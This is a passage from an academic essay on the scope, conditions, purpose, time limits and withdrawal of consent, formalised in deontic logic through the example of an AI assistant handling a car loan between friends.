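1. the giver has consented, then or earlier, and has not revoked her consent;
2. the available reliable evidence sufficiently supports interpreting her as intending her behaviour to apply to that act; and
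3. the enhanced reliable evidence, which includes what the receiver would learn from the checks he has a duty to make, also sufficiently supports this.

Evidence is reliable if both parties must reasonably accept that it bears on how to interpret the consent. It can include conventions, the conversation and what the receiver knows about the giver. The receiver needs more evidence when a misunderstanding would do more harm. Dougherty argues that consent matters morally because the receiver can appeal to it to justify himself to the giver. The guest with the Labrador can do this easily, since his host told him to bring his dog.

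Ichikawa objects that Dougherty's principle turns a duty to check for consent into part of the consent. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and the doctor can't tell whether he understood. On the principle, the biopsy is outside the scope of his consent. The doctor then learns more about how the patient speaks and becomes confident that he meant the biopsy. The biopsy is now within the scope, although the patient has done nothing new. It seems more natural to say that the patient consented all along and that the doctor had a separate duty to make sure, so a doctor who went ahead without checking would be careless but would not commit assault.

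The principle also gives odd results where prejudice is common. A surgeon with a foreign degree who works among xenophobic patients would need evidence that each patient accepts a foreign-trained surgeon. Ichikawa argues that without this evidence, the operation would count as an assault even if the patient had no such prejudice. Dougherty has since given up a 2013 view that also had trouble with private prejudices, because any secret "dealbreaker" could make sex nonconsensual.

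Woodard worries more about whether the principle gives guidance. Ana might complain that Ben should have asked, and Ben might complain that she should have mentioned such an unusual preference. Both appeal to what they can justify to each other, so that appeal doesn't settle who is right. Bromwich similarly argues that the principle doesn't explain which evidence people must reasonably accept or how much checking is enough, so anyone who applies it has to rely on intuition. Dougherty concedes much of this.

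Ichikawa's objection seems right about what scope is, and it fits the design with separate fields for the fact of consent and the evidence for it. But the Due Diligence Principle is still a sensible rule for when to act. An assistant can't read Ana's mind, so it needs such a rule whatever scope turns out to be.

### A borrowed car in a demolition derby

Bromwich gives the example of a new car lent to a friend, who may run errands in it but may not enter it in a demolition derby, a contest in which drivers deliberately ram each other's cars. Suppose Ben enters Ana's car in one. Under all three principles, this is outside the scope of "take the car", because Ana didn't intend to permit it, Ben couldn't have correctly understood her as permitting it, and no convention or remark supports that interpretation. On Manson's account, the derby differs from the football on the radio because wrecking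 a car breaches a separate norm, to which Ana made no exception.

The principles disagree only when Ana's mind and the evidence come apart.

| What happens | Intentions | Communication | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana says "take the car" and has never thought about derbies | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Ana secretly hopes that Ben will enter the derby | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Ana leaves a note on the driver's seat permitting the derby, and Ben hasn't read it | Inside | Outside until he reads it | Inside |
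| Ben asks about "the derby", and Ana says yes because she thinks it is a parade | Outside | Outside | Outside if Ben ought to have checked |

In the last case Ben almost certainly should have checked, because the car is at stake and one question would have revealed the mistake. If the derby were something like a parade and a misunderstanding would do no harm, her yes might be enough on the evidential view.

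These disagreements hardly affect what the assistant should do on Saturday. If Ana secretly hopes that Ben will enter the derby, the assistant has no sign of it and should treat the derby as outside the scope of her consent. If there is a note that the assistant hasn't seen, it should do the same until it finds the note. The principles matter more afterwards, when Ana and Ben argue about whether he wronged her.

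### "The car or the bicycle"

Writing a scope in formal logic brings a new difficulty, which begins with the word "or". If Ana says, "You may take the car or the bicycle," Ben will conclude that he may take the car, that he may take the bicycle, and that the choice is his. Von Wright made the same observation about "you may work or relax", in a remark that Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, quote. The inference has the name free choice permission (∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and"):

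P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq)

The inference from "Ben may take the car or the bicycle" to "Ben may take the car" isn't valid in standard deontic logic, where Pp means roughly that p is true in at least one acceptable situation. If Ben takes only the bicycle in every acceptable situation, then "he takes the car or the bicycle" is true in all of them, but he isn't permitted to take the car. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports that logicians and linguists have proposed various accounts of the inference but still don't agree on one.

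The obvious remedy is to add free choice to the logic as a rule. Governatori and Rotolo show in four lines why this fails.

```
1.  p  →  (p ∨ q)          propositional logic
2.  Pp →  P(p ∨ q)         from 1
3.  Pp →  (Pp ∧ Pq)        from 2, by free choice
4.  Pp →  Pq               from 3
```

Let p be "Ben takes the car" and q be "Ben sells Ana's flat". By line 4, if Ben may take the car, he may sell the flat. Since q can be anything, one permission implies every other, and nothing is then obligatory.

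Line 2 is the weak point. It uses a rule of ordinary deontic logic that extends permission for one thing to whatever logically follows from it. The rule is harmless if "permitted" only means "not ruled out", but it is a bad rule for consent, because Ana has never told Ben anything about "the car or the flat".

Governatori and Rotolo therefore drop this rule for strong permission in their basic systems. They also restrict free choice. They write Ps for strong permission and Pw for weak permission.

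```
(Ps(p ∨ q) ∧ O¬p)           →  Psq
(Ps(p ∨ q) ∧ Pwp ∧ Pwq)     →  (Psp ∧ Psq)
```

By the top rule, if Ben may take the car or the bicycle and taking the car is forbidden, he may take the bicycle. By the bottom rule, if neither is forbidden, he may take either one.

Table manners show why the restrictions are needed. Etiquette lets a dinner guest eat or talk but forbids talking while eating. Unrestricted free choice gives the guest separate permissions to eat and to talk, so once she starts eating, talking is both permitted and forbidden. Under the restricted rules, talking is forbidden once she starts eating, and the logic derives only the permission to eat. Ana's offer may work the same way if she means that Ben can have one vehicle but not both. The program would then also store the rule that if he takes the car, he must leave the bicycle.

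Before Ana speaks, standing prohibitions cover both the car and the bicycle. Her consent has to defeat both, as r2 defeats r1, before the program applies the free-choice rules. Otherwise the program would have a permission to choose between two forbidden options. Governatori and Rotolo likewise assume that a separate stage of reasoning has already resolved conflicts between norms.

These rules can still produce explicit permissions that nobody gave. Suppose Ana says, "You may take the car or not," and the program stores it literally as Ps(p ∨ ¬p). This is a tautology, a statement that is true whatever happens, and adding "or q" to it produces a logically equivalent statement. The logic treats equivalent statements alike, so the bottom rule gives Ben a strong permission for any q that isn't forbidden, such as picking up shells on the beach. Governatori and Rotolo suggest an extra axiom by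 which nobody can strongly permit a tautology. In practice, the program could avoid storing statements like "You may take the car or not" as permissions.

### Why "drive" must not mean every way of driving

Free choice causes less trouble if permission applies to acts instead of sentences. Areces, Cassano and colleagues (2025), in *Deontic Action Logics*, develop a logic of this kind that goes back to the philosopher Krister Segerberg. An act type stands for the set of its realisations, the particular ways of doing it, and the type is permitted only if every one of them is. The symbol ⊔ joins two types as alternatives, and ⊓ means doing both at once. One of the axioms is:

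P(α ⊔ β) ↔ (P(α) ∧ P(β))

This gives free choice in both directions, meaning that "A or B" is permitted exactly when A and B are each permitted. It doesn't let permission for one act imply permission for every act. Permission to take the car doesn't extend to "take the car or sell the flat", because the second option includes acts that aren't permitted.

Treating types as sets also lets a program reason about kinds of act. A hierarchy of act types records which types are kinds of which others:

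```
Doing something with Ana's car
├── Selling it
└── Driving it
    ├── Driving it in a demolition derby
    ├── Driving it after drinking
    └── Ordinary driving
        └── Driving to the new flat
            └── Driving to the new flat by the ring road
```

Every drive to the new flat is an ordinary drive. So if Ana permits all ordinary driving, Ben may drive to the new flat, even if she has never heard of it. The inference goes only from the general to the specific. If Ana had permitted only the trip to the flat, Ben could not conclude that he may drive anywhere else.

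The axioms of Areces and colleagues show why storing Ana's words one level higher, as permission for driving, would go wrong.

```
1.  driving    =  driving ⊔ (driving ⊓ drinking)
2.  P(driving) →  P(driving ⊔ (driving ⊓ drinking))
3.  P(driving) →  P(driving ⊓ drinking)
```

Line 1 holds because drinking while driving is already a kind of driving, so adding it changes nothing. Line 2 replaces one side of the equation with the other, and line 3 follows from the free-choice axiom. Therefore, if Ben may drive, he may drink while driving. Adding a prohibition on drinking while driving doesn't help, because in this logic only an impossible act can be both permitted and forbidden. The program would conclude that drinking while driving is impossible.

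The same step permits both drinking at the wheel and the trip to the new flat, so the program can't just drop it. Governatori and Rotolo discuss another reading of permission for a type, called the open reading, in which permission to board a plane means that at least one way of boarding is acceptable, but possibly not all. With this reading, the assistant could no longer infer that Ben may drink at the wheel or that he may make the trip to the new flat. It could infer only that he may drive in some way.

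Keeping the strict reading and choosing a narrower type, here ordinary driving, works better. The program could instead permit all driving and list exceptions. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) handles special cases this way. In its example, one ought not to kill a dog, but one ought to kill it if it is attacking a child. The general rule includes the attack as a condition that blocks the rule. The equivalent for the loan would be "Ben may drive unless he has been drinking or is in a derby".

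Nobody will remember to list every exception, and if the list omits stunt driving, the program will permit it. With the narrower type, an act that nobody has classified isn't yet permitted, so the assistant has to ask. An unnecessary question is the safer mistake when the car belongs to someone else. Exceptions still suit restrictions the giver has stated, such as the ban on Scottish syringes. If Ana says "no dogs in the car", the program can add one exception without changing the hierarchy.

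The program also needs "is part of" links, because "is a kind of" links don't cover acts like moving the driver's seat, which is part of driving but not a kind of driving. Permission to drive should cover these parts only when Ben does them as part of the permitted act. For example, he may start the engine to drive to the flat, but not to sit in the warm car all night.

The hierarchy also has to stay as it was when the person consented. Suppose a biobank's donors permit "research", and years later someone classifies "calculating insurance premiums" as research. The scope of the donors' consent would grow without any action by them. A consent record should therefore name the version of the hierarchy it relies on.

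### The scope of the car loan

The scope field now has an entry beside Ana's own words.

| Field | Car loan |
|---|---|
| Act | Take the car |
| Scope | Ordinary driving of the car, with the acts that are normally part of it |

The scope field leaves out Saturday, the boxes and the fuel because they have their own fields. The shared background and the evidence determine what counts as ordinary. How a language model should judge this is a separate question. The assistant can now check four acts that Ben might propose. "Inside" means only that the act is within the scope of Ana's consent, since nobody has asked Carla yet.

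| Act | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the new flat by the ring road | Inside | It is a kind of ordinary driving, and there is no norm about the route |
| Fold down the back seats to fit the boxes | Inside | It isn't a kind of driving, but it is a normal part of carrying things by car |
| Enter the car in a demolition derby | Outside | It is a kind of driving but not of ordinary driving |
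| Tow a hired trailer | Unknown | The hierarchy doesn't classify it, and owners differ about whether they mind |

The assistant should ask Ana about the trailer before Ben hires one. If she answers, "Fine, but not on the motorway," the program adds towing to the scope, with the motorway as an exception.

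## Conditions, purpose and time limits

If Ana lets Ben tow a trailer but not drive on the motorway, she limits how he may use the car. Other conditions don't concern how he uses the car, and whether she has consented at all may depend on them.

### Restricting consent and giving it conditionally

Chadha argues that consent can be conditional in two ways. A person can restrict its scope, so that she waives some claims and keeps others. She can also make the act of consent itself conditional, so that she waives nothing unless the condition holds. Chadha calls this conditionally tokening consent and illustrates it with a case called Mother. On Monday, Aliyah tells Beau that if he visits his mother on Wednesday, she hereby consents to his entering her flat on Friday. If Beau doesn't visit his mother, Aliyah has not consented to anything, despite what she said on Monday.

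Commands provide one reason to believe in conditional consent. In Bandages, a doctor tells a nurse, "If the patient is alive in the morning, change the bandages." Suppose the command is unconditional and only its content is conditional, with "if" read as in propositional logic. The nurse then has to make sure that either the patient is dead or the bandages are fresh, and could obey by killing the patient. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington avoids this result by holding that the doctor issues no command unless the patient is alive. Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, treats some promises similarly, such as a promise to mow the lawn tomorrow on condition that the other person does the laundry today. If people consent by speaking, as Chadha assumes, it would be odd if they could not consent conditionally too.

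A program that put Aliyah's condition inside her permission would go wrong in much the same way as the nurse. Let v be "Beau visits his mother" and e be "Beau enters the flat". In propositional logic, "if v, then e" is equivalent to ¬v ∨ e, so the program would store Ps(¬v ∨ e) and apply the restricted free-choice rules. If the standing prohibition on entering still applies, those rules give Beau only permission to skip the visit. If the program has already lifted the prohibition, they let him enter whether he visits or not. The program must therefore keep the condition outside the permission and test it before deriving the permission.

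### The Conjunction Thesis

Conditional consent may still be unnecessary if every condition is really a restriction of scope. Whether it is depends on what Chadha calls the Conjunction Thesis: if A has a claim against p being the case, then for any q, A also has a claim against p and q both being the case. For a claim that A holds against B, this is:

O(B, A, ¬p) → O(B, A, ¬(p ∧ q))

On this thesis, Aliyah's claim against Beau's entering on Friday comes with two narrower claims, one against his entering after visiting his mother and one against his entering without visiting her. Aliyah attaches her condition by waiving only the first. Since q can be any proposition, the same method turns every condition into a restriction of scope.

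Anyone who builds a program on standard deontic logic accepts the thesis, perhaps without noticing. In that logic, a duty extends to whatever follows from it, and "Beau doesn't enter" implies "Beau doesn't both enter and visit his mother". When Aliyah waives the narrower claim, the program must also remove her general claim against entry, because otherwise it will derive the narrower one again.

Liberto implicitly denies the thesis. In the case Chadha takes from her work, Jo does not want Casey to have sex with Jo while Casey is in pain, perhaps from a headache. Jo has legitimate discretion over whether Casey has sex with Jo, but not over whether Casey has a headache at the time. Jo therefore has a claim against the sex but no separate claim against sex-with-a-headache. Jo may still refuse or stop because of the headache. More generally, *Intention and sexual consent* (Liberto, 2017) suggests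 that people's intentions about a sexual encounter may not match their rights over it.

The same reasoning suggests that Aliyah decides who enters her flat but not whether Beau visits his mother. If so, she has no claim against the combination of the two, so she has none to waive. But she can surely attach the condition. Chadha concludes that people who deny the Conjunction Thesis have a further reason to accept conditional consent. On their view, Aliyah waives her ordinary claim against entry on condition that Beau visits his mother.

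A defender of the thesis could reply that a claim against "entering after a visit" is just Aliyah's claim against entry, applied to one situation in which Beau might enter, so it gives her no authority over the visit. This reply seems fair, and it makes the dispute look partly like the earlier one about how finely to divide rights.

The distinction matters in legal cases such as *R v Linekar*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1994. A prostitute consented to sex with Linekar on condition that he pay her £25 afterwards, and he left without paying. The court held that her consent was legally valid. Chadha argues that Linekar lacked morally valid consent whether or not the thesis is true. If it is true, the woman consented to paid sex and he had unpaid sex. If it is false, the woman may have consented only on condition that he paid, in which case she did not consent at all. Chadha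 suggests separate criminal offences for the two situations.

A condition that a partner wear a condom is easier to treat as part of the act. Tilton and Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, explain such cases by saying that the act that took place was not the one the person agreed to. They compare this to letting visitors in to inspect the windows, which does not permit them to come back in the middle of the night. Their explanation fits a condition of payment afterwards less well, because payment does not change what happens during the act.

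A condition can also fail without anyone lying (deception raises separate questions about validity). In a case Chadha calls Condom, Amrit consents to sex with Bilal only if he wears a condom, and he doesn't notice that it has come off. He has acted without her consent, though he may be blameless.

### Can anything be a condition?

Chadha leaves open whether a person can make her consent depend on any proposition at all. Aliyah might consent to Beau's entering on condition that he murders his mother, or that he believes she does not consent. In another example, Agnes consents to sex with Barry on condition that she reaches climax before he does. If that condition counts and Barry fails to meet it, he has had sex without her consent, and he might have committed a crime if he knew he was an unskilled lover. Chadha thinks this would extend the criminal law too far.

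The condition about Beau's belief is useless to an assistant that acts for him. If the assistant concludes that Aliyah consents, Beau will believe it and the condition fails. If it concludes that she doesn't, the condition holds. The default logic that Piazza and Sabatini use handles this circularity by applying a rule only if the rule's assumptions remain consistent after its conclusion is added. A rule that assumes Aliyah does not consent therefore can't be used to conclude that she does. The assistant then leaves the prohibition on entry in place, which is the safe result.

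For most other strange conditions, the assistant can ask the giver what she meant, so it doesn't need a theory of which ones count. It should not act as if a condition holds until it has evidence that it does.

### One test or many

Suppose Ana had said, "If the roads are clear, take the car on Saturday." The program could check whether the roads are clear once, to decide whether Ana consents, or check again for each drive. In the rules below, t is any time on Saturday.

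```
Guard on the event that creates the permission
g1:  AnaSaysYes, Clear(08:00)     ⇒   AnaConsentsToBen
g2:  AnaConsentsToBen             ⇒P  BenDrives(t)

Guard on each act
h1:  AnaSaysYes                   ⇒   AnaConsentsToBen
h2:  AnaConsentsToBen, Clear(t)   ⇒P  BenDrives(t)
```

The guard on the event corresponds to Chadha's conditional consent, and the guard on each act corresponds to a restriction of scope. The two guards produce different results if the weather changes.

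| Weather on Saturday | Ben wants to drive at | Guard on the event | Guard on each act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear at 08:00, icy from 15:00 | 17:00 | Permitted | Not permitted |
| Icy at 08:00, clear from noon | 14:00 | Not permitted | Permitted |

In Mother, both guards have the same result for entry, because whether Beau made the visit on Wednesday is settled by Friday. With icy roads, Ana almost certainly cares about the conditions during each drive, so the program should put the guard on the act. If the assistant can't tell which she meant, it can require both tests until it has asked her.

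The program also needs a rule for what to do when it has no information. In an example from Piazza and Sabatini, a religious norm says that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, small leather boxes that contain scripture, unless it is night. The norm applies if their logic can prove that he is a man and that he is praying, and cannot prove that it is night. Storing Ana's condition as "if the roads are clear" means the assistant has to check the weather before Ben can drive. If the program stored it as "unless the roads are icy", Ben could drive whenever the assistant had not checked.

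### "Just fill it up"

Ana's actual words contain something that looks like a condition. Suppose the program stores it as one:

```
AnaSaysYes, TankFull  ⇒  AnaConsentsToBen
```

On Saturday morning the tank is half empty, so the program concludes that Ana has not consented and Ben may not take the car. Unless he brings petrol in a can, he can meet the condition only by driving the car to a petrol station, which the program forbids.

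Changing the condition to "Ben will have filled the tank by tonight" removes the deadlock, but then nobody can know during the day whether Ben has consent. If he gets to the petrol station after it has closed, he will have driven Ana's car all day without her consent, which is a harsh result for a friend who forgot the petrol. Chadha finds the same structure in *Linekar*.

It is more natural to understand Ana as asking Ben to take on a duty that begins when he takes the car. *Logical foundations of Smart Contracts* (2025) describes "obligation-producing" actions, which place obligations on whoever performs them. Taking the car would be one. Symboleo, a formal language for legal contracts, has a suitable format, which *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts* (2024) sets out:

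```
trigger      ->  O(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)
BenTakesCar  ->  O(Ben, Ana, true, BenFillsTank)
```

The format has two places for conditions, the trigger and the antecedent. Here the trigger is Ben taking the car, and the antecedent is "true" because Ana added no further condition. If she had said, "Fill it up if you use more than half a tank," the antecedent would be that he uses more than half a tank.

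Ana's power to release Ben from a duty does not by itself let her impose a new one. Ben plausibly accepts the duty to refuel by taking the car on terms he knows about, so the assistant has to pass on Ana's whole message. If it tells him only "Ana says yes", it is doubtful that he has agreed to refuel.

On this reading, Ben wrongs Ana by returning the car without refuelling it, but not by driving it, because she consented to the drive. In *Modelling Legal Contracts as Processes*, breaking a primary obligation brings a secondary one into effect, such as an obligation to pay damages. For Ben, the secondary obligation might be to pay Ana for the petrol.

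Ana could also have made Ben's promise to refuel a condition of her consent. Chadha notes that some writers understand *Linekar* this way, taking the condition to be the promise of payment, not the payment itself. Ben would then meet the condition by promising before he set off. If he later forgot the petrol, he would break his promise but would not lose Ana's consent. For a loan between friends, this has much the same effect as the duty to refuel.

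### What it is to act for a purpose

Ana said that Ben could take the car "to move your boxes". She may only have been repeating the reason he gave, but her consent would hardly cover a day of driving paying passengers. If her words do set a limit, the program needs a way to identify which drives are for moving boxes.

A common solution is to give each purpose a name. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) criticises this because the names usually have no further meaning in the system. If Ben enters "moving boxes" as the reason for a trip to the beach, the program has no grounds for refusing.

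*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) defines an action as being for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for satisfying that purpose as well as possible. The action need not succeed or be the only way to reach the goal, but it must not be redundant, so leaving it out of the plan must make the result worse.

Their formal model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent planning under uncertainty. It lists the possible states and actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward for each action, which measures how far it serves the purpose. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of taking action a in state s, and acting as well as possible afterwards, is:

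Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ t(s, a)(s′) · V(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, t(s, a)(s′) is the probability of moving to state s′, and V(s′) is the best value available from there. An action is not for the purpose if another action has a higher value. It is also not for the purpose if its value is zero or less, since the agent could have stopped instead.

In their example, a physician takes an X-ray and sends it to his own private practice for a further test. The hospital allows this only for treatment, and an auditor suspects that he did it for the fee. The X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis with probability 0.9. If it isn't, the practice's test makes a diagnosis possible with probability 0.8. A diagnosis is worth 12 and sending the record is worth nothing in itself. With γ set at 0.9 for illustration, the values are:

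| Is the X-ray enough? | Action | Value for treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Diagnose now | 12 |
| Yes | Send the record, then diagnose | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |
| No | Send the record, then diagnose if the test works | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 |
| No | Stop | 0 |

If the X-ray was enough for a diagnosis, sending it only caused delay, so the physician did not send it for treatment. If it wasn't enough, sending it was the best plan for treatment, even if the test then failed. The auditor still can't prove that the physician was trying to help the patient, because someone who only wanted the fee would also have sent the X-ray. So the method can catch some violations of an "only for treatment" rule, but Tschantz and colleagues consider proving compliance practically impossible. The result reverses for a "not for profit" rule, which the physician has kept if nobody planning for profit would have acted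 as he did.

They also checked their definition against ordinary usage in a survey with 187 usable responses. Participants read about a hospital case worker who shared a patient's record under a rule that allowed this only for treatment. When the worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the worker had obeyed the rule. When the worker planned only to cut costs but the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the worker had not obeyed it. This supports the planning definition over one based on results, although the stories mentioned plans explicitly, which may have led people to think about them. Under the planning definition, Ben's trip to the new flat with his boxes is for moving even if the landlord never turns up with the keys.

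Requiring the best plan is too strict for a car loan, because Ben would break the limit by taking a slow route. In the medical simulations, when a physician had a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a patient, reading that patient's record counted as being for treatment only if it would improve the patient's care about 9,700 times as much as studying general medical literature would. A hospital might want a rule that strict to protect records, but Ana presumably doesn't mind if Ben is a bit inefficient. The assistant could stop requiring the best plan and keep the test for redundancy. A stop for packing tape would then pass if Ben needs the tape, and a trip to the beach would fail.

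Even under the looser test, an "only for moving boxes" rule would forbid Ben to drive to the petrol station and take the car back to Ana, though he owes her both. Once the boxes are in the new flat, these drives are redundant because they do nothing more to move the boxes. The purpose has to include the duties that come with the loan.

People also do things for several reasons at once. In the earlier report *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is hard to apply when one plan serves several purposes. If Ben chooses a route to the flat that also takes him past a friend's house, the assistant can reasonably allow it, but if he doubles the length of the trip to see the friend, the assistant should ask Ana.

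### Start times, deadlines and expiry

"On Saturday" gives the permission a start and an end. It also implies a deadline for Ben's duty to return the car. In the formulas below, ∃ means "there is", t₀ is when Ben takes the car and t₁ is when he returns it.

```
Permission:  BenDrives(t) is permitted only if Sat 00:00 ≤ t < Sun 00:00
Return:      Takes(t₀)    →  ∃t₁ (t₀ < t₁ ≤ Sun 00:00 ∧ Returns(t₁))
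Fuel:        Returns(t₁)  →  TankFull(t₁)
```

The fuel formula specifies how full the tank must be when Ben returns the car. If it required only that he fill the tank at some point on Saturday, he could fill it at nine in the morning and bring the car back empty.

On Friday evening, Ana has already consented, but Ben isn't allowed to take the car until Saturday. The assistant can already use her consent to plan the move, for example by arranging a time with the landlord.

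A permission ends when its time runs out, but a duty can outlast its deadline. *Literature Review* (2019), a survey of how to give contracts a formal meaning, refers to deadlines for obligations and "life spans" for permissions. When Ben's permission to drive Ana's car ends at midnight, nobody has done anything wrong. But if he still has the car, he has broken his duty to return it and must still bring it back. A program with a single expiry date for the whole loan might delete the duty along with the permission and treat Ben as owing Ana nothing.

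If Ben is stuck in traffic at midnight, then under the formulas he may not drive, and he has also violated his duty to return the car. It would be absurd for the assistant to tell him to leave it on the motorway. One solution is to add a secondary duty to return the car promptly and permission to drive it back. It would be even better for the assistant to notice the delay at eleven and ask Ana for another hour.

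Some limits depend on events instead of dates. *A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts* (2025) converts contract terms into Symboleo, including deadlines such as "within two weeks of the buyer's payment". Records for AI agents and robots include both kinds of limit. The robot consent record in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a start and end time. In *Anumati* (2026), which describes how one software agent can record its acceptance of another's policies, consent can last until a given time or until an event such as a new version of the policy. Ana could lend Ben the car "until my sister gets here", but then the assistant needs a way to find out when her sister arrives.

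Expiry is useful because it ends consent even if Ana forgets to withdraw it. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) found that permissions users legitimately gave to AI agents could still be exploited after the circumstances that justified them had changed. If a giver names no end date, the program should store the end as "unknown", not "never", and the assistant should check with the giver before relying on old consent.

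### Conditions, purpose and time in the car loan

The original record had no place for duties that come with a permission, so the program needs to add one.

| Field | Car loan |
|---|---|
| Conditions | None stated |
| Duties | Once Ben has taken the car, return it with a full tank by the end of Saturday |
| Purpose | Moving Ben's boxes, including the drives needed to refuel and return the car |
| Time | Saturday, from 00:00 to 24:00 local time |

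Suppose the landlord is late and Ben wants to keep the car until Sunday lunchtime to finish the move. He would still be using it for the purpose Ana had in mind, but the time she gave him would be over, so the assistant would have to ask her for new consent.

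## Withdrawal and its effects

Ana can also end the loan early. At eleven on Saturday morning, with Ben's boxes half loaded, she writes to his assistant, "I need it back." On Friday she used a normative power to release Ben from his duty to leave the car alone, and now she uses the same power to reimpose that duty. Withdrawal is more like an order than consent is, because it leaves Ben with a duty he did not have a moment before.

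As soon as she withdraws her consent, the standing prohibition (r1) applies again, so the program doesn't need a new one. Until then, her consent continues without any effort on her part. In Goodin's example, a parent lends out a car and then falls asleep. The borrower still has permission, although the parent is no longer thinking about the car.

### Why a later no beats an earlier yes

A person can withdraw consent just by saying so, but can't withdraw a promise that way. If Ana promises to help Ben carry boxes, she can't free herself by announcing that she takes the promise back. Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, asks why consent is different. In one example, Bethany lets a neighbour take a shortcut across her lawn, then changes her mind because she wrongly thinks the neighbour stole her garden gnome. It would be wrong for the neighbour to cross the lawn today, even though the neighbour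 can prove who the real thief is and knows that Bethany will later say the shortcut would have been fine.

Dougherty argues that Bethany's autonomy alone does not explain why her present refusal overrides the consent she gave last week. That earlier decision was also hers, so a neighbour who acted on it would still be letting her run her own life. Dougherty therefore compares two rules that people could live by, one that gives priority to the present refusal and one that makes the first consent binding.

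People can get similar results under either rule if they plan ahead. Under the binding rule, cautious people can consent "on condition that I still want this on the day". Under the revocable rule, people who want to bind themselves can promise not to withdraw. The rules differ more when people forget these precautions. Under the revocable rule, someone who makes no such promise may lose his nerve and miss an operation he needed. Under the binding rule, someone who forgets to add a condition may end up like Antonio, who tells his boyfriend he can enter Antonio's home whenever he likes, and can't withdraw that consent when the two become bitter enemies. Dougherty thinks Antonio's mistake is more worrying, but admits that this may not decide the matter.

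Dougherty's other argument is that it is usually easier to find out whether someone objects now than whether she agreed earlier, and on what terms. If Maria invites Daniel home from a bar and then changes her mind, any judgment about her consent under the binding rule would depend on what each of them remembers of a conversation over drinks.

This argument is weaker for an assistant that keeps every message. Dougherty makes a similar allowance for contracts, which make it easy to know what the parties agreed. The remaining argument, from flexibility, still seems good enough for a car, because on Friday Ana couldn't know everything that might happen on Saturday.

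Some contracts restrict withdrawal. If Ben had rented the car under an agreement that Ana couldn't cancel, her message would have been only a request. Landlords usually have to give reasonable notice before they can end a tenant's use of a flat. A consent record therefore needs an entry for whether the giver can withdraw and how much notice she must give.

On Dougherty's view, a promise not to withdraw consent has a different effect, because it gives Ana a reason to leave her consent in place but doesn't take away her power to end it. If her "sure" included a promise not to interfere, as Thomson thinks everyday permission usually does, she may break that promise by asking for the car back. Ben can then complain, and perhaps she owes him the price of a van, but he can't keep driving the car.

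### Consent that is meant to be final

On the day of a canyon swing, a woman named Jessica told her boyfriend, Clayton, that he needed to push her if she couldn't jump. At the edge of the cliff she repeatedly told him not to, but he pushed her anyway, and afterwards she was glad. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, argues that Clayton wronged her because her refusal at the edge ended her earlier consent, even though she had meant that consent to be final.

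Sun argues that Jessica would have to know more before giving final consent, because the stakes are higher, and that some of what she needs to know is about herself. Someone who tries on a dress can agree to wear it today, but she has little basis for agreeing to wear it unaltered in a year, when her body or taste may have changed. Similarly, Jessica could have watched dozens of videos of canyon swings without learning how frightened she would be. Her consent was still valid until she revoked it, because she knew enough to give ordinary, revocable consent.

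Sun puts more weight on bodily integrity, which concerns how a person experiences her body at a particular moment. Autonomy might favour the plans Jessica made when she was calm, but the bodily integrity at stake is that of the frightened Jessica on the cliff. Sun holds that the earlier Jessica had no authority to take away the later Jessica's means of protecting herself.

The best case for consent that can't be withdrawn comes from people who expect to lose their judgement. Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that the Sirens' song can't lure him off course. Dougherty accepts that Odysseus's earlier consent prevails if the song has driven him mad, and finds it plausible that a surgeon may carry on when a patient who agreed to an operation without anaesthetic begs him to stop. Sun thinks this surgeon violates the patient, because fear and pain are legitimate reasons to withdraw consent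 and people tend to underestimate both in advance. Sun adds that withdrawing consent should be easier than giving it, since acting on someone's body without consent wrongs her and holding back usually doesn't.

Intuitions divide even in a variant by the philosopher Andy Egan, where the Sirens' song changes what Odysseus wants without driving him mad. Dougherty thinks the crew must then untie him, but a conference audience voted 27 to 10 that they could leave him tied up.

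Sun's view seems safer for an assistant, which is poorly placed to decide that Ana's "no" doesn't express what she really wants. But Sun's arguments cover only high-stakes consent about the body, and Sun allows that consent about property, such as consent to a gift, can be irrevocable. The gift example only weakly supports an irrevocable loan, because someone who gives her car away no longer owns it or has any power over it, while Ana still owns hers.

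### Before Ben knows

Suppose Ana decided at ten to withdraw her consent but didn't message Ben until eleven. Ben was in a basement with no signal, so the message reached him at noon. When did her consent end?

If consent is an attitude, Ana's consent presumably ended at ten. If consent requires an outward act, as Manson and Dougherty hold, withdrawal plausibly requires one too, in which case her consent ended at eleven. On Goodin's account, it also seems to have ended at eleven, because Ana made an outward commitment to Ben as well as an inward one and has to undo both.

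Silent withdrawal is harder to accept than silent consent. The father at the security camera makes his son's act less wrong by silently consenting, whereas Ana's silent withdrawal makes Ben someone who wrongs her, with no chance to avoid it. A defender of the mental view can answer that Ben is blameless. The forfeiture argument Renzo used for the motorcycle also seems to apply. If Ben asks at half past ten whether everything is fine and Ana deliberately says yes, she has no complaint about the next half hour, whatever she privately thinks.

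Ana's consent can end before Ben learns that it has. If it lasted until he learned, he could prolong it by switching off his phone. Keiser's two duties better explain the hour before noon, when Ben goes against Ana's will but doesn't run an unjustified risk of doing so unless he has made himself hard to reach.

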